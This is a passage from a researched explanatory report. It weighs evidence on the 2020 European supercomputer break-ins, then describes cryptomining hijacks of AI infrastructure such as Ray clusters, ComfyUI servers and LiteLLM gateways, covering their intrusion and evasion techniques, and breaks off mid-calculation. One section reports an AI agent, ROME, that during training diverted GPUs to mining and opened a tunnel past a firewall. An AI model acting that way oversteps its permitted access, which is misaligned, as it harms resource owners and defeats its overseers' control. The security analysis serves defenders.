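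## Was the 2020 wave of European supercomputer break-ins about mining?

In May 2020 about a dozen European universities and research centres cut off access to their supercomputers after intruders got in. Within a week most press reports said the intruders had come to mine cryptocurrency. Somebody did mine on academic machines that spring, but nobody has publicly shown that mining software was on any of the European supercomputers the reports named.

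### The break-ins

The earliest known break-in was in Freiburg, Germany, on NEMO, a cluster for neuroscience, particle physics and microsystems engineering. The attacks there may have begun on 9 January, according to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* (2020). The intruders used a stolen user account and then gained administrator rights. An article from the news site BleepingComputer, reposted by The Cyber Post, reports seven attacks in total. They became public only in May.

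On 11 May the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, offline. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020), in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*, explain that after a warning from another site, the manufacturer, Cray/HPE, had found traces on the machine of an exploit, a way of using a software flaw to break in or gain extra rights. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, identifies that site as Jülich, in western Germany. James Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist, led the response at the University of Bath, where the intruders also reached the Balena cluster.

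The same day, bwHPC's *IT security incident*, a notice from the research computing network of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, listed five more systems as unavailable. They included two in Karlsruhe and Hawk in Stuttgart, one of the fastest machines in Europe. Jülich and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich announced security incidents on 14 May, and the Technical University in Dresden closed its Taurus system too. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) announced on 16 May that it had suspended outside access. By then Patrick Beuth of Der Spiegel had counted at least nine attacked supercomputers in Germany alone, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*.

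The sites announced the break-ins in a different order from the one in which they happened. Jülich's warning had reached Edinburgh by 11 May, three days before Jülich told the public anything. Davenport wrote to a senior colleague on 19 May that there was "strong evidence" of the attack in Germany before the UK, and that it had probably entered the UK through ARCHER.

The intruders moved between sites with stolen logins for SSH, the program that researchers use to connect to remote machines. SSH can use a pair of files called keys instead of a password. The user keeps the private key and copies the public key to every machine they want to reach. Anyone who has the private key can then log in to all of those machines, unless the user has chosen to protect it with a passphrase. Researchers with accounts on several clusters sometimes leave a private key on one so that they can copy data to the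 next. An intruder with administrator rights can read every key on the machine. Each user's SSH files also list the machines they have visited, and sometimes include instructions for logging in to them, so the intruder can see where to try the keys. The intruder logs in to the next cluster as one of its own users, gains administrator rights there and repeats the process. Operators can't easily prevent this, because they can't tell from the public key on their machine whether the private key has a passphrase.

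Recovery took nine days at Bath but much longer at some other centres. ARCHER reopened after its operators had replaced every password and key, and users then needed both to log in. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, or KIT (2020), brought its two clusters back in mid-June and later added a second login factor. The University of Duisburg-Essen's supercomputer did not resume regular operation until September, and then with restrictions, according to the university's flyer *IT security*.

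### What EGI reported

On 15 May, the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which coordinates research computing across Europe, published an advisory on two incidents. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* quotes the advisory as saying that they "may or may not be correlated". One was a mining operation. In the other, intruders left two hidden files on the machines they broke into, neither of them a miner.

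The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that EGI said a malicious group was targeting academic data centres "for CPU mining purposes", that is, to mine on their ordinary processors. PCrisk's *Linux Malware targets High-Performance Computers* describes how the group divided up the hijacked machines. Some ran a hidden Monero miner, some passed the miners' messages along a chain of relays to the mining server, and others carried the intruders' own connections. Miners on compute nodes often need such a relay to reach the internet, and a chain of them also hides the mining server's address from the victim. One miner ran only at night, presumably to avoid detection, according to CryptoSlate.

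The last server in the chain was a private mining pool. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reports that it was still online on 16 May and that the attackers probably ran it. Many public pools show each wallet's earnings, so using a private one kept outsiders from working out how much the attackers made.

The group almost certainly wanted the coins, since it would hardly have needed the relays, the night schedule and its own pool just to make its break-ins look like mining. But the press reports on the advisory do not name any supercomputer on which it mined, and The Cyber Post reports only that the victims were in China, the United States and Europe. In a notice of 20 May, EGI (2020) wrote more cautiously that attackers had targeted many facilities across Europe, with mining malware "in some instances". It added that there was so far no evidence that the data centres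 in its own federation had been affected.

One of the two hidden files, `.fonts`, is a very simple program that runs any command with administrator rights. An intruder who has gained those rights once can leave it behind and use it to regain them later from an ordinary account. The other file, `.low`, deletes the intruder's traces from the machine's logs. Both were in a system folder for font settings, where few people would look.

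These files connect several of the named countries and sites. People in Germany, the UK, Spain and Switzerland had uploaded samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. The physicist Robert Helling analysed the files after break-ins at LRZ and at the physics faculty of Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University. In Britain, one centre circulated the checksums (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) of its two files on 13 May, and Davenport reproduces both. The checksum for `.low` matches one in Cado's list, so the intruder there used the same log cleaner that appears among Cado's samples.

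Cado lists six samples of the program that gives administrator rights and eight of the log cleaner, but no miner. This is only weak evidence that the intruders did not mine, because they could have deleted a miner before anyone found it, or a victim could have found one and not uploaded it.

### Were the two incidents the work of one group?

Cado argued that they probably were. Intruders in both incidents had logged in from the same hijacked machine at a university in Kraków, at around the same time. Cado also examined the certificate that the private pool server used to identify itself. Eight other servers had used the same certificate at some point, which suggests that the same people had set them up. One was on the China Science and Technology Network, from which the intruders who left the hidden files had also logged in. Another belonged to a supercomputer cluster at a well-known American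 university.

The Kraków machine is suggestive, but several groups can use the same hijacked server. Trend Micro's researchers found that rival mining gangs often end up on the same cloud servers. Help Net Security's *Linux malware backdoors supercomputers* describes Kobalos, a program that gave intruders hidden access to research clusters and was discovered by the security company ESET. On most of the infected machines, the intruders had also tampered with SSH to steal logins. ESET called the 2020 incidents "perhaps unrelated" to Kobalos, and investigators told ESET that Kobalos was in use before those incidents. If the incidents were unrelated to Kobalos, at least two groups were collecting researchers' logins, and both could easily have ended up on the same machine.

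The certificate is better evidence, because only nine servers on the internet appear to have used it. However, it links the pool to a machine on a Chinese research network, not to the hidden files. Cado describes that machine as linked to both incidents, but accounts of the British logins give a different address on the same network. The network serves many institutions, so different attackers could have hijacked the two machines. Cado also contradicts itself about the pool server, placing it first in the mining incident and a few lines later in the other one.

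It is still reasonable to guess that one group carried out the break-ins. But even if it did, and mined on some of the machines, it did not necessarily mine on all of them. The Kraków login and the certificate are some evidence of who broke into the European centres, but they reveal very little about what the intruders did there.

### How the press made it one story

Reporters relied mainly on EGI's advisory and Cado's analysis. ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, published on 16 May, noted that none of the affected organisations had released any details about the intrusions. BornCity's *Many super Computers in Europe down after hack* (2020) shows how quickly the explanation changed. It first reported speculation about Chinese espionage and said that the purpose was unclear, but the author added a section headed "It's about crypto mining" after reading about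 Cado's findings.

Cado itself was more careful. It wrote that EGI had reported mining malware and that, "if true", criminals after money were likelier culprits than spies. Its co-founder Chris Doman told ZDNet that there was no official evidence that a single group was responsible for all the break-ins. Most of these qualifications disappeared as other outlets retold the story:

- The Cyber Post and Infosecurity Magazine attributed mining to both of EGI's incidents.
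- G5 Cyber Security's *Supercomputer Intrusions Trace to Cryptocurrency Miners* described the `.fonts` file as a loader for mining malware, although it only gives administrator rights.
- Data Center Dynamics opened by stating as fact that mining malware had infected supercomputers across Europe, and quoted Cado's "if true" further down.
- INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still presented mining as the established purpose on 29 May, after Edinburgh had denied it.

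The technical explanation changed in a similar way. BornCity, citing Doman's analysis, reports that the attackers appeared to have gained administrator rights through a Linux flaw, CVE-2019-15666, and then installed a Monero miner. In Cado's post, CVE-2019-15666 appears only in a quotation from an anonymous Slashdot commenter, who said that he worked on British supercomputers and that the intruders were "possibly" using it. Doman may have had other evidence, but the post doesn't include any.

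Engström (2020), a specialist at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, also accepted the mining account. In *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad*, he told the centre's users that the intruders had used their administrator rights to mine cryptocurrency and to record logins for other systems. Staff at supercomputing centres exchange information privately, so he may have known more than the newspapers did. But his own centre had not been broken into, and he did not say which centres had found mining software.

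### What the operators said

Within days, a University of Edinburgh spokesman called media reports connecting the ARCHER incident with mining "incorrect", and The Block amended its article on 21 May. The university also said that the intruders had affected a small number of user accounts, and that it had found no sign of any effect on research, client or personal data. Paul (2020), in *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack*, quotes much of this statement, even though the headline attributes the incidents to mining. In their official report on the incident in July, Simpson and colleagues mention neither mining nor any other purpose.

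Edinburgh's denial deserves a lot of weight. Its staff could examine the machine, with help from Cray/HPE and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They also had no obvious reason to hide a miner, since it would have worried their users less than an intruder with unknown aims. But they were still investigating when they issued the denial, and the intruders in the British case had a tool for deleting their traces, which also weakens the assurance about data.

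LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, took a similar view in LRZ's interview *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), published while outside users still had no access. He called mining "merely a hypothesis that has not yet been proven" and said that LRZ constantly monitors its systems and would have noticed at once if power consumption had suddenly gone up. This is a good argument against mining on a large part of LRZ's main machine, which has about 300,000 cores. It is less convincing against mining on a few nodes or on processors that were already busy, which would hardly have changed the power consumption.

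Davenport's account of Bath, the most detailed from any victim, does not report a miner. An email about ARCHER reached Bath late on 11 May, and a small team began work on it the next day. They found that one affected account could also log in to Bath's cluster, Balena. On the afternoon of 13 May the system administrator concluded that intruders had compromised the cluster, and the team took it offline. Davenport's update of 19 May mentions "evidence of preparatory work by the hackers", but no evidence either way on whether they had taken anything.

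In June 2026 Davenport said that he and others were still unconvinced by the mining explanation, which "might well be camouflage". Intruders have used miners as cover in other cases, but he offers no evidence that they did so here. A decoy is useful only if somebody finds it, and nobody has reported finding a miner at Bath. The miners that EGI described were hidden, and at least one ran only at night, so whoever installed them seems to have wanted them to go unnoticed.

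His remarks about the exploit may matter more. He says that people without access to classified information still do not know how the intruders gained administrator rights, but that the intruders seem to have used a zero-day, a flaw the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. If so, it was not the flaw in the press reports, which already had a catalogue number from 2019. A zero-day would count somewhat against an ordinary criminal group, because zero-days are valuable to spies, while mining gangs mostly rely on known flaws, which still work on the many machines that lack the latest updates. But criminals buy and find zero-days too. Bath put Balena back into service on 22 May with updated software, without knowing whether the update had fixed the flaw.

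The timing also counts against mining as the motive. A miner earns money each day it runs, so an intruder who wants coins has a reason to start at once. The intruders first got into NEMO about four months before the break-in became public, and Bath treated 3 May as the start of the attack on Balena, ten days before the shutdown. Neither centre is known to have found a miner. The intruders may have mined too lightly for anyone to notice, or they may have been collecting machines so they could start mining on all of them together. But the evidence from the named centres directly shows only that they were getting into more machines and preparing to stay there, which would be useful to a miner, a spy or somebody who sells access.

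### Was it espionage?

The first popular theory was that a foreign state wanted research on COVID-19. On 13 May, The Register's sources speculated that ARCHER was a target for hostile states because biologists and epidemic modellers could use it, according to Vumetric's *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER hit with SSH-nixing cyber attack* (2020). The same day, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers with links to China were targeting American organisations studying the virus. The Slashdot commenter then posted two addresses from which the intruders had logged in, both in China. ARCHER's operators did set up priority queues for urgent COVID-19 projects that spring.

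The Chinese addresses are poor evidence because EGI listed their networks as compromised, along with the university in Kraków. An intruder who moves from one hijacked machine to the next appears to come from the latest one. Kranzlmüller said that nothing supported the suspicion of China. The American warning was not about European supercomputers, and it came four months after the first break-in at Freiburg.

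The January date is a bigger problem for the theory, because the World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March, and Kranzlmüller said that LRZ had no major coronavirus projects at the beginning of the year. NEMO's main fields were not medical. Kranzlmüller argued that outsiders would find it hard to use the researchers' specialised data and algorithms, and that the researchers publish such results anyway. According to BornCity, he told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that LRZ's logs showed no sign of large amounts of data leaving.

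Some of these objections are weaker than they look. A government might pay well to see a result months before publication. Small files can be valuable, and logs are less reliable when the intruders have a program for editing them. An intruder who arrived in January for another reason could have started looking for coronavirus research in April. A spy also wouldn't need to be interested in the virus. Hawk, for example, also does industrial work, and companies do not publish everything they compute.

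There is less evidence for the COVID-19 theory than for the mining theory. EGI described miners, relays and a pool server, but nobody has publicly identified a stolen research file or an attempt to search for one. More general espionage is harder to rule out, because a careful spy might leave no traces except the hidden files and stolen logins.

### What the investigations have produced

Benjamin Adjei, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government who had attacked LRZ and other European supercomputers, and why. The government answered on 12 August that it did not yet know the culprits, their motives or their aims (Adjei, 2020, *IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen*). Bavaria's criminal police were leading the investigation at LRZ and coordinating with federal agencies and the police of other affected German states.

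Bavaria's domestic intelligence service was also involved, through its Cyber-Allianz-Zentrum. The service takes on cases in which officials can't initially rule out a state attacker, as well as attacks on systemically important institutions, so its involvement doesn't mean that Bavaria suspected a foreign government.

The government wrote that, to its knowledge, no attack on a university in the past ten years had led to the theft of unpublished or confidential research data. This statement may not cover LRZ, the main Bavarian victim, because LRZ belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, not a university. The government put LRZ's additional costs at zero and said nobody could quantify the harm to science. LRZ's main machine had returned to unrestricted service on 16 June, and its smaller Linux cluster on 1 July.

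Neither the Bavarian police nor the NCSC appears to have published a finding about motive since then, and no arrests or charges are publicly known. The case against Roach and Stubbings also took years to become public, so the lack of news does not prove that investigators have given up.

### Site by site

In the table, "shown" means a security team described actual miners. "Asserted" means the press called a site a victim of mining without confirmation from its operator.

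| Site | Was there mining? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed academic machines in China, North America and Europe | Shown | EGI's advisory describes hidden Monero miners and relays, and Cado Security examined the pool server |
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | Denied | The university called such reports incorrect, as The Block records |
| LRZ, near Munich | Asserted; the director doubts it | LRZ calls mining unproven and cites its power monitoring |
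| CSCS, Switzerland | Asserted | SecurityWeek includes it in a mining campaign, but CSCS called the background unclear |
| Jülich and Taurus (Dresden) | Asserted | SecurityWeek lists them as victims of the same campaign |
| Five systems in Baden-Württemberg, including Hawk | Asserted | SecurityWeek lists them too, but the notice from bwHPC gives no motive |
| NEMO, Freiburg | Asserted | The Cyber Post includes it in its account of cryptojacking |
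| Physics cluster, Ludwig Maximilian University | Asserted | The ZDNet story includes it, but Helling's analysis covers the two hidden files |
| Balena, Bath | Unknown; the response leader doubts it | Davenport found signs of preparation and reports no miner |
| University of Duisburg-Essen | Unknown | University of Duisburg-Essen mentions a cyber attack without a motive |

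## How are AI and cloud GPU clusters taken over for mining?

Intruders needed researchers' logins to get into supercomputers in 2020, but they can often get into AI and cloud clusters without a login because the owners have left the software that runs the cluster open to the internet. In February 2018 the security company RedLock reported that intruders were mining on Tesla's machines after getting in through a Kubernetes control panel that had no password. In 2020 other intruders put miners on tens of clusters through Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning work on Kubernetes, according to the security team of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Kubeflow's control panel is normally reachable only from inside the cluster, but some users had opened it to the internet, probably for convenience.

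### Ray and the first ShadowRay campaign

Ray, software that spreads AI work over a cluster, runs its users' programs on whichever machines are free. The interface that accepts these programs did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run any program on the cluster. This does little harm on a closed network, but many users run Ray on machines that are reachable from the internet.

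This weakness is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public list of software flaws, but Ray's developers at Anyscale dispute that it is a flaw. According to *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks, they argue that nobody should use Ray outside a strictly controlled network. Their position is defensible, since Ray exists to run other people's code and a lot of cluster software relies on the surrounding network for protection. But it left owners with no fix to install, so a fully updated cluster could still be open to attack, and a tool that looks for outdated versions would not detect the problem.

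The first known campaign against Ray ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and hit education, cryptocurrency and biopharma organisations, among others. Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, discovered it and named it ShadowRay. The intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and other secrets, and copied data from running AI systems. They had controlled some of the machines for at least seven months.

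Oligo Security called the attacks on Ray the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. The Kubeflow break-ins happened more than three years earlier, so the claim is true only if an exposed control panel does not count as a flaw. Anyscale takes roughly that position on Ray.

### How ShadowRay 2.0 worked

In early November 2025, researchers at Oligo Security found a second campaign using the same weakness. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes it to new attackers, who used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

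The attackers began by sending a tiny test job to Ray servers across the internet. The job only made the receiving machine contact a free online service that logs such contacts. Any machine in the log would evidently run a stranger's job, so the attackers did not have to examine servers one at a time. An owner might have noticed a single short job that nobody on the staff had submitted.

The attackers then submitted real jobs in the same way. Ray keeps a history of jobs and their error messages, which outsiders can read on an exposed server. When a program failed, the attackers looked up the reason and sent a corrected version. Some of their programs continued only on machines with at least four processors, and later at least eight, probably because the attackers were finding many machines too small to be worth using.

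On an ordinary network, an intruder who controls one machine still has to break into the next. With Ray, the attackers could list every active node and submit a job to each one by name, using a standard feature that researchers use to place their own work. A defender watching for break-ins between nodes would have seen only normal job scheduling.

Another program counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested 60 percent of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the attackers chose this share to avoid notice, but they also found that about 60 percent of the nodes on one large cluster were running at full load. Anyone who checked one of those nodes would have seen the heavy use. The limit may also have helped the job start, because Ray makes a job wait until the resources it requests are free, and a job that requested the whole cluster might have waited forever.

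To keep their access, the attackers opened remote-control connections from the hijacked machines to their own servers. One connection stayed open for 22 hours. They also set the machines to fetch new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-hosting site, so an owner who deleted only the miner would have had it back within 15 minutes. The miner ran under names that resembled parts of the Linux system, and it connected to its mining pool over an encrypted connection that looked like ordinary web traffic.

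Several gangs competed for the same clusters. The IronErn440 scripts searched for other miners by name, shut them down and blocked the machine from reaching rival pools. Some versions also stopped any program other than their own miner that used more than a quarter of a processor. On an AI cluster, the owner's programs also use that much, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the gangs often ended legitimate jobs. This seems inconsistent with the 60 percent limit, because a researcher may overlook a slow cluster but would notice a training run that keeps stopping. The attackers may have considered rivals a bigger threat to their income than the owner was.

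The attackers also used some of the hijacked clusters to search for more exposed Ray servers to take over, and others to run a tool that overloads websites. In some cases they aimed this tool at a port that mining pools often use, which may have been another move against competitors.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, after the researchers reported it. The attackers were back on GitHub, a similar site, by 10 November. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. Closing the accounts interrupted the supply of new instructions but did not make the clusters any more secure.

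### How many clusters did they hijack?

Press accounts of ShadowRay 2.0 tend to feature the number of exposed Ray servers, which Lumelsky and Elbaz put at over 200,000 in one passage and over 230,000 in another. The figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for devices reachable from the internet, and is not a count of victims. The researchers confirmed that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already hijacked, but gave no total.

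Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and record attacks. Only a few thousand Ray servers were visible at the time of the first campaign. Part of the increase since then must come from the growth of AI, but researchers also set up decoys when a weakness is well known, and nobody has published how many there are. An exposed server may be anything from one person's test machine to the entrance to a large cluster.

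The best evidence of scale comes from individual clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz found one with more than a thousand active nodes and another with a terabyte of memory. In the campaign's second phase, the attackers rose to first place among more than 100 miners in their pool. This shows that they were mining successfully, but a miner could lead a pool of that size with a lot of computing power or fairly little.

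The researchers' employer sells a product that detects this kind of attack, and they recommend it in the article, so they had a commercial reason to make the campaign sound large. The core of their account is still believable because they describe the attackers' scripts in detail and both GitLab and GitHub acted on their reports.

### Did the miners use the GPUs?

ShadowRay 2.0 almost certainly mined on ordinary processors. Its main miner was XMRig, the usual program for mining Monero, and processor use reached 99 percent on several clusters.

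The evidence about GPUs is weaker, at least for the first phase. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers sought out clusters with A100s, a type of data-centre GPU. They concluded that a hidden miner was running on one machine because 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. But a loaded but unused AI model would look much the same. They also identify the hidden program as XMRig, which is commonly used to mine Monero, and Monero's algorithm runs badly on GPUs.

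In the second phase, the attackers added Rigel, a GPU miner, and a wallet for Zano, a coin mined on GPUs. Neither is useful for mining Monero on a processor, so the attackers clearly meant to use the GPUs by then and probably did. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report any GPU mining speeds. The SANSAR malware of 2026 went further by falsifying GPU readings to hide its GPU miner.

### What else did the intruders take?

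The attackers copied the login details for a MySQL database from the settings of jobs running on a hijacked cluster. Those details gave full control of the database, which was part of a company's live product. The machines also held cloud logins and security tokens, and the attackers searched for logins to Amazon's cloud.

On one server, the attackers could reach a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, AI models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say it would unpack to petabytes, but that would require compression by a factor of more than 4,000, which is hard to believe for code and model weights. They write that the attackers "could steal" models from the hijacked machines, but do not report that any were stolen.

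Some summaries drop this distinction. In its entry on the campaign, the cloud security company Wiz lists source code, proprietary AI models and datasets among the things the attackers copied out, but the original research clearly supports only the theft of the database login.

The attackers may also have copied models without leaving any sign of it. Much of the published evidence comes from Ray's job history, which does not record commands typed into a remote-control connection. An intruder with such a connection for 22 hours would have had time to copy 240 gigabytes over a fast line.

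### Image-generation servers

The clearest case of GPU mining in 2026 involved single machines more than clusters. It targeted servers running ComfyUI, a program for making images with AI that people often run on rented cloud machines with powerful GPUs. Censys, a company that maps the internet for security purposes, came across the campaign in March 2026 and describes it in *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet*.

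Some add-ons for ComfyUI run any code a user types in, so if a server has no login, strangers can run code there too. If a server lacked a suitable add-on, the attackers tried to install one through ComfyUI's add-on manager. Their code returned a blank image so that the job finished without an error, and they then erased the job history.

The attackers had left their files on an open server, so Censys could read the log of one of their scans. It covered about 6,400 addresses:

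| What the attackers' scan found | Servers |
|---|---|
| Running ComfyUI | 624 |
| Also had the add-on manager | 359 |
| Confirmed vulnerable | 214 |
| Successfully attacked in that cycle | 97 |

Even these 97 may include decoys (honeypots). The log shows that the attackers ran into many of them, and Censys also filtered out many before counting just over 1,000 exposed ComfyUI servers on the whole internet.

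The malware mined Monero on a machine's processors and Conflux, a coin suited to GPUs, on its graphics cards. An updated version in April also switched each Nvidia GPU to a mode in which only one program can use it, so once the miner was using a GPU, neither a rival gang nor the owner could. ShadowRay 2.0's operators, by contrast, had left 40 percent of a cluster to its owner. An owner who only occasionally makes images might not notice the miner for days, but anyone who tried to make one would soon find that something was wrong.

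The attackers also turned the machines into relays for other people's internet traffic. Relaying needs a network connection but very little computing power, so it can earn money without reducing mining income.

### AI gateways and the Amazon Bedrock case

Other attackers in 2026 targeted AI gateways, which are servers that pass requests from a company's programs to AI models hosted elsewhere. LiteLLM is a widely used program for running these gateways. A gateway holds the keys to the company's accounts with AI providers, so an attacker who controls it may be able to use the models at the company's expense, which is known as LLMjacking.

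On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace noticed that a rented Amazon server named LiteLLM-Proxy was repeatedly contacting mining servers. The rented server had permission to use Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that the intruder had downloaded the mining program XMRig, and SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* adds that the activity was consistent with Monero mining.

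The attack involved one server and was less of an attack on AI computing than the headlines suggest. Permission to use Bedrock lets a program send questions to a model and receive answers, but gives no control over the GPUs that run the model, so nobody could have mined on those. A gateway mostly forwards messages and does not need its own GPU, so the miner almost certainly ran on a few ordinary processors, as it would have on any hijacked web server. Darktrace's own text, published by KBI.Media as *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, likewise treats the location of the mining as the notable thing about the case.

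The cloud permissions on such a server can be more useful to a miner than its processors. Someone with a suitable cloud login can start new machines in the victim's name, with GPUs if the account allows them, and leave the victim with the bill. This does not require exposed AI software. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which intruders used stolen logins to mine through two of Amazon's computing services.

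In August Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at three kinds of AI system. In a LiteLLM gateway, the intruders first collected keys and passwords, then prepared the machine for mining, removed other gangs' miners and used a stolen password to copy more keys from the gateway's database. In Kestra, a program that automates sequences of tasks, the intruders looked for secrets in neighbouring programs and installed a miner. In RAGFlow, which connects AI models to a company's documents, the intruders planted code to capture new keys users entered, but Microsoft found no miner.

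In both cases with a miner, the intruders adjusted a processor setting that speeds up Monero's algorithm, which again suggests mining on ordinary processors. The intruders went after credentials in all three cases. Microsoft chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often intruders in AI systems mine cryptocurrency.

### PoeLLM

The largest known campaign of 2026 also involved LiteLLM. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, reported in October that malware it calls PoeLLM had infected more than 3,400 servers since April, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Most of the victims seemed to be running outdated AI software such as LiteLLM or Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Hundreds of others were running non-AI software, either a PDF converter or a tool for storing code (Markovic, 2026, *Cryptomining botnet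 hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*).

PoeLLM is named after a poem on GitHub. Infected machines need the address of the attacker's current server, and defenders usually search malware for such addresses so they can block them. PoeLLM picks four words from fixed places in the poem and looks each one up in a built-in dictionary, where "driver", for example, stands for 92. The four numbers form the address, so the attacker only has to change four words to move to a new server. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs pointed out that the poem contains no links, files or encrypted text that would raise suspicion (Kapko, 2026, *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*).

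Starting in May, the attacker searched the internet for servers running LiteLLM and the PDF converter. Each infected server then searched for and attacked others. The attacker most likely got into LiteLLM through a flaw that its developers had fixed in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Owners who had updated promptly were therefore probably safe from it, whereas Ray's users had no update to install. Microsoft thinks the intruders in its LiteLLM case used the same flaw. The two attacks could be connected, but the flaw was public by then and anyone could have used it.

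The figure of 3,400 is firmer than the count of exposed Ray servers because it refers to infected machines. There is also good evidence that many of them mined cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware reports that the first 900 victims were linked mainly by their contact with Kryptex, a Russian mining service. The ComfyUI attackers used Kryptex too, but anyone can use it, so this doesn't show that the two attacks were connected. Black Lotus Labs believes that PoeLLM's operator speaks Italian.

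It is less clear whether PoeLLM used GPUs. Ollama servers often have them, but XMRig, one of its two miners, normally runs on CPUs. Kapko also quotes English describing the botnet as "a private army of AI-enabled proxies", meaning hijacked machines that can relay attacks and might let their controller use an AI model. English was warning about what the operator could do, and said his team was still investigating what the operator had achieved beyond mining and searching for victims.

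Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) describes later malware, found in versions from mid-November, that imitates a library of AI models. When an Ollama server downloads a model from it, crafted file names cause part of the download to be saved outside the models folder, where it installs mining software. This malware also finds its server through a short poem, so it may be the work of the same operator or an imitator. The source is a private blog, and an AI model carried out the analysis, so the details need confirmation.

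Attackers will probably target any AI software exposed to the open internet, judging by what decoy servers have recorded. Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM and other AI services for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks, including mining, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, used a decoy language-model server to catch a program that gave its operator remote control of the machine and could install a miner.

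### The AI agent that mined

One case may not have involved an intruder. Researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba were training ROME, an AI agent that carries out programming tasks by running commands on a computer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), briefly describes the incident.

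Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from servers being used to train an AI agent, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a configuration mistake or a break-in. The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared their times with records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the team found from the logs that the agent had started the relevant steps itself.

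The researchers report that the agent diverted GPUs from training to mining. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which that computer could use to get past the firewall. The agent's instructions did not mention mining or such connections, and its tasks did not require them.

The paper calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of the training, which would mean the agent did these things because they somehow helped it towards its goal. That could explain the search of the internal network, since an agent stuck on a task might look for other resources. It is much harder to see how mining would have helped, because coins do not improve the score on a programming task and the mining took computing power from the agent's own training.

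The mining may have a more ordinary explanation. The researchers built their training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and attackers sometimes hide miners in public code. An agent that installed such a package would have started the mining without aiming to. It might also have reproduced a mining setup from the code it had learned from. The payment address would help to identify the cause, because if it belonged to a known criminal, a contaminated package would be the obvious explanation. In their account of the incident, the researchers do not give an address, name the coin or say how long the mining lasted.

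The story reached the general press in March 2026, in articles such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). "Freed itself" is an overstatement, because the agent acted outside the limits its developers had intended, but they do not report that it copied itself anywhere or escaped their control. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

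The researchers tightened the restrictions on the agent and changed its training. They built tasks with hidden security traps, such as a coding job in which altering a protected system file looks like a shortcut, and trained the agent on examples of doing the work safely. Like the employees at Sarov and CSIRO, ROME already had legitimate access to the machines. Its developers could investigate its behavior only by reading its logs.

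## What does a stolen cluster earn, and what does it cost its owner?

Reports on hijacked clusters rarely give the thieves' earnings, but anyone can estimate them from the speed of the machines, the number of coins the network issues and the price of a coin. By this method, a supercomputer with 100,000 processor cores would have earned about $1,700 a day from Monero in late November 2026. Owners usually lose several times what the thieves earn, although the ratio depends heavily on what the owners count as a loss.

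### A supercomputer mining Monero

Monero's network issues about 432 new coins a day. On 26 November 2026 the price of a coin fell from $525.36 to $446.54 in less than five hours, according to Belov (2026) in *Monero’s Delisting Nightmare Continues*. At the lower price, all Monero miners together were earning about $193,000 a day.

A thief's share of the mined coins is h / (H + h), where h is the hash rate of the stolen machines and H is the network's hash rate before they joined. The stolen machines count towards the total, so a thief who matched the existing network's hash rate would get half the coins.

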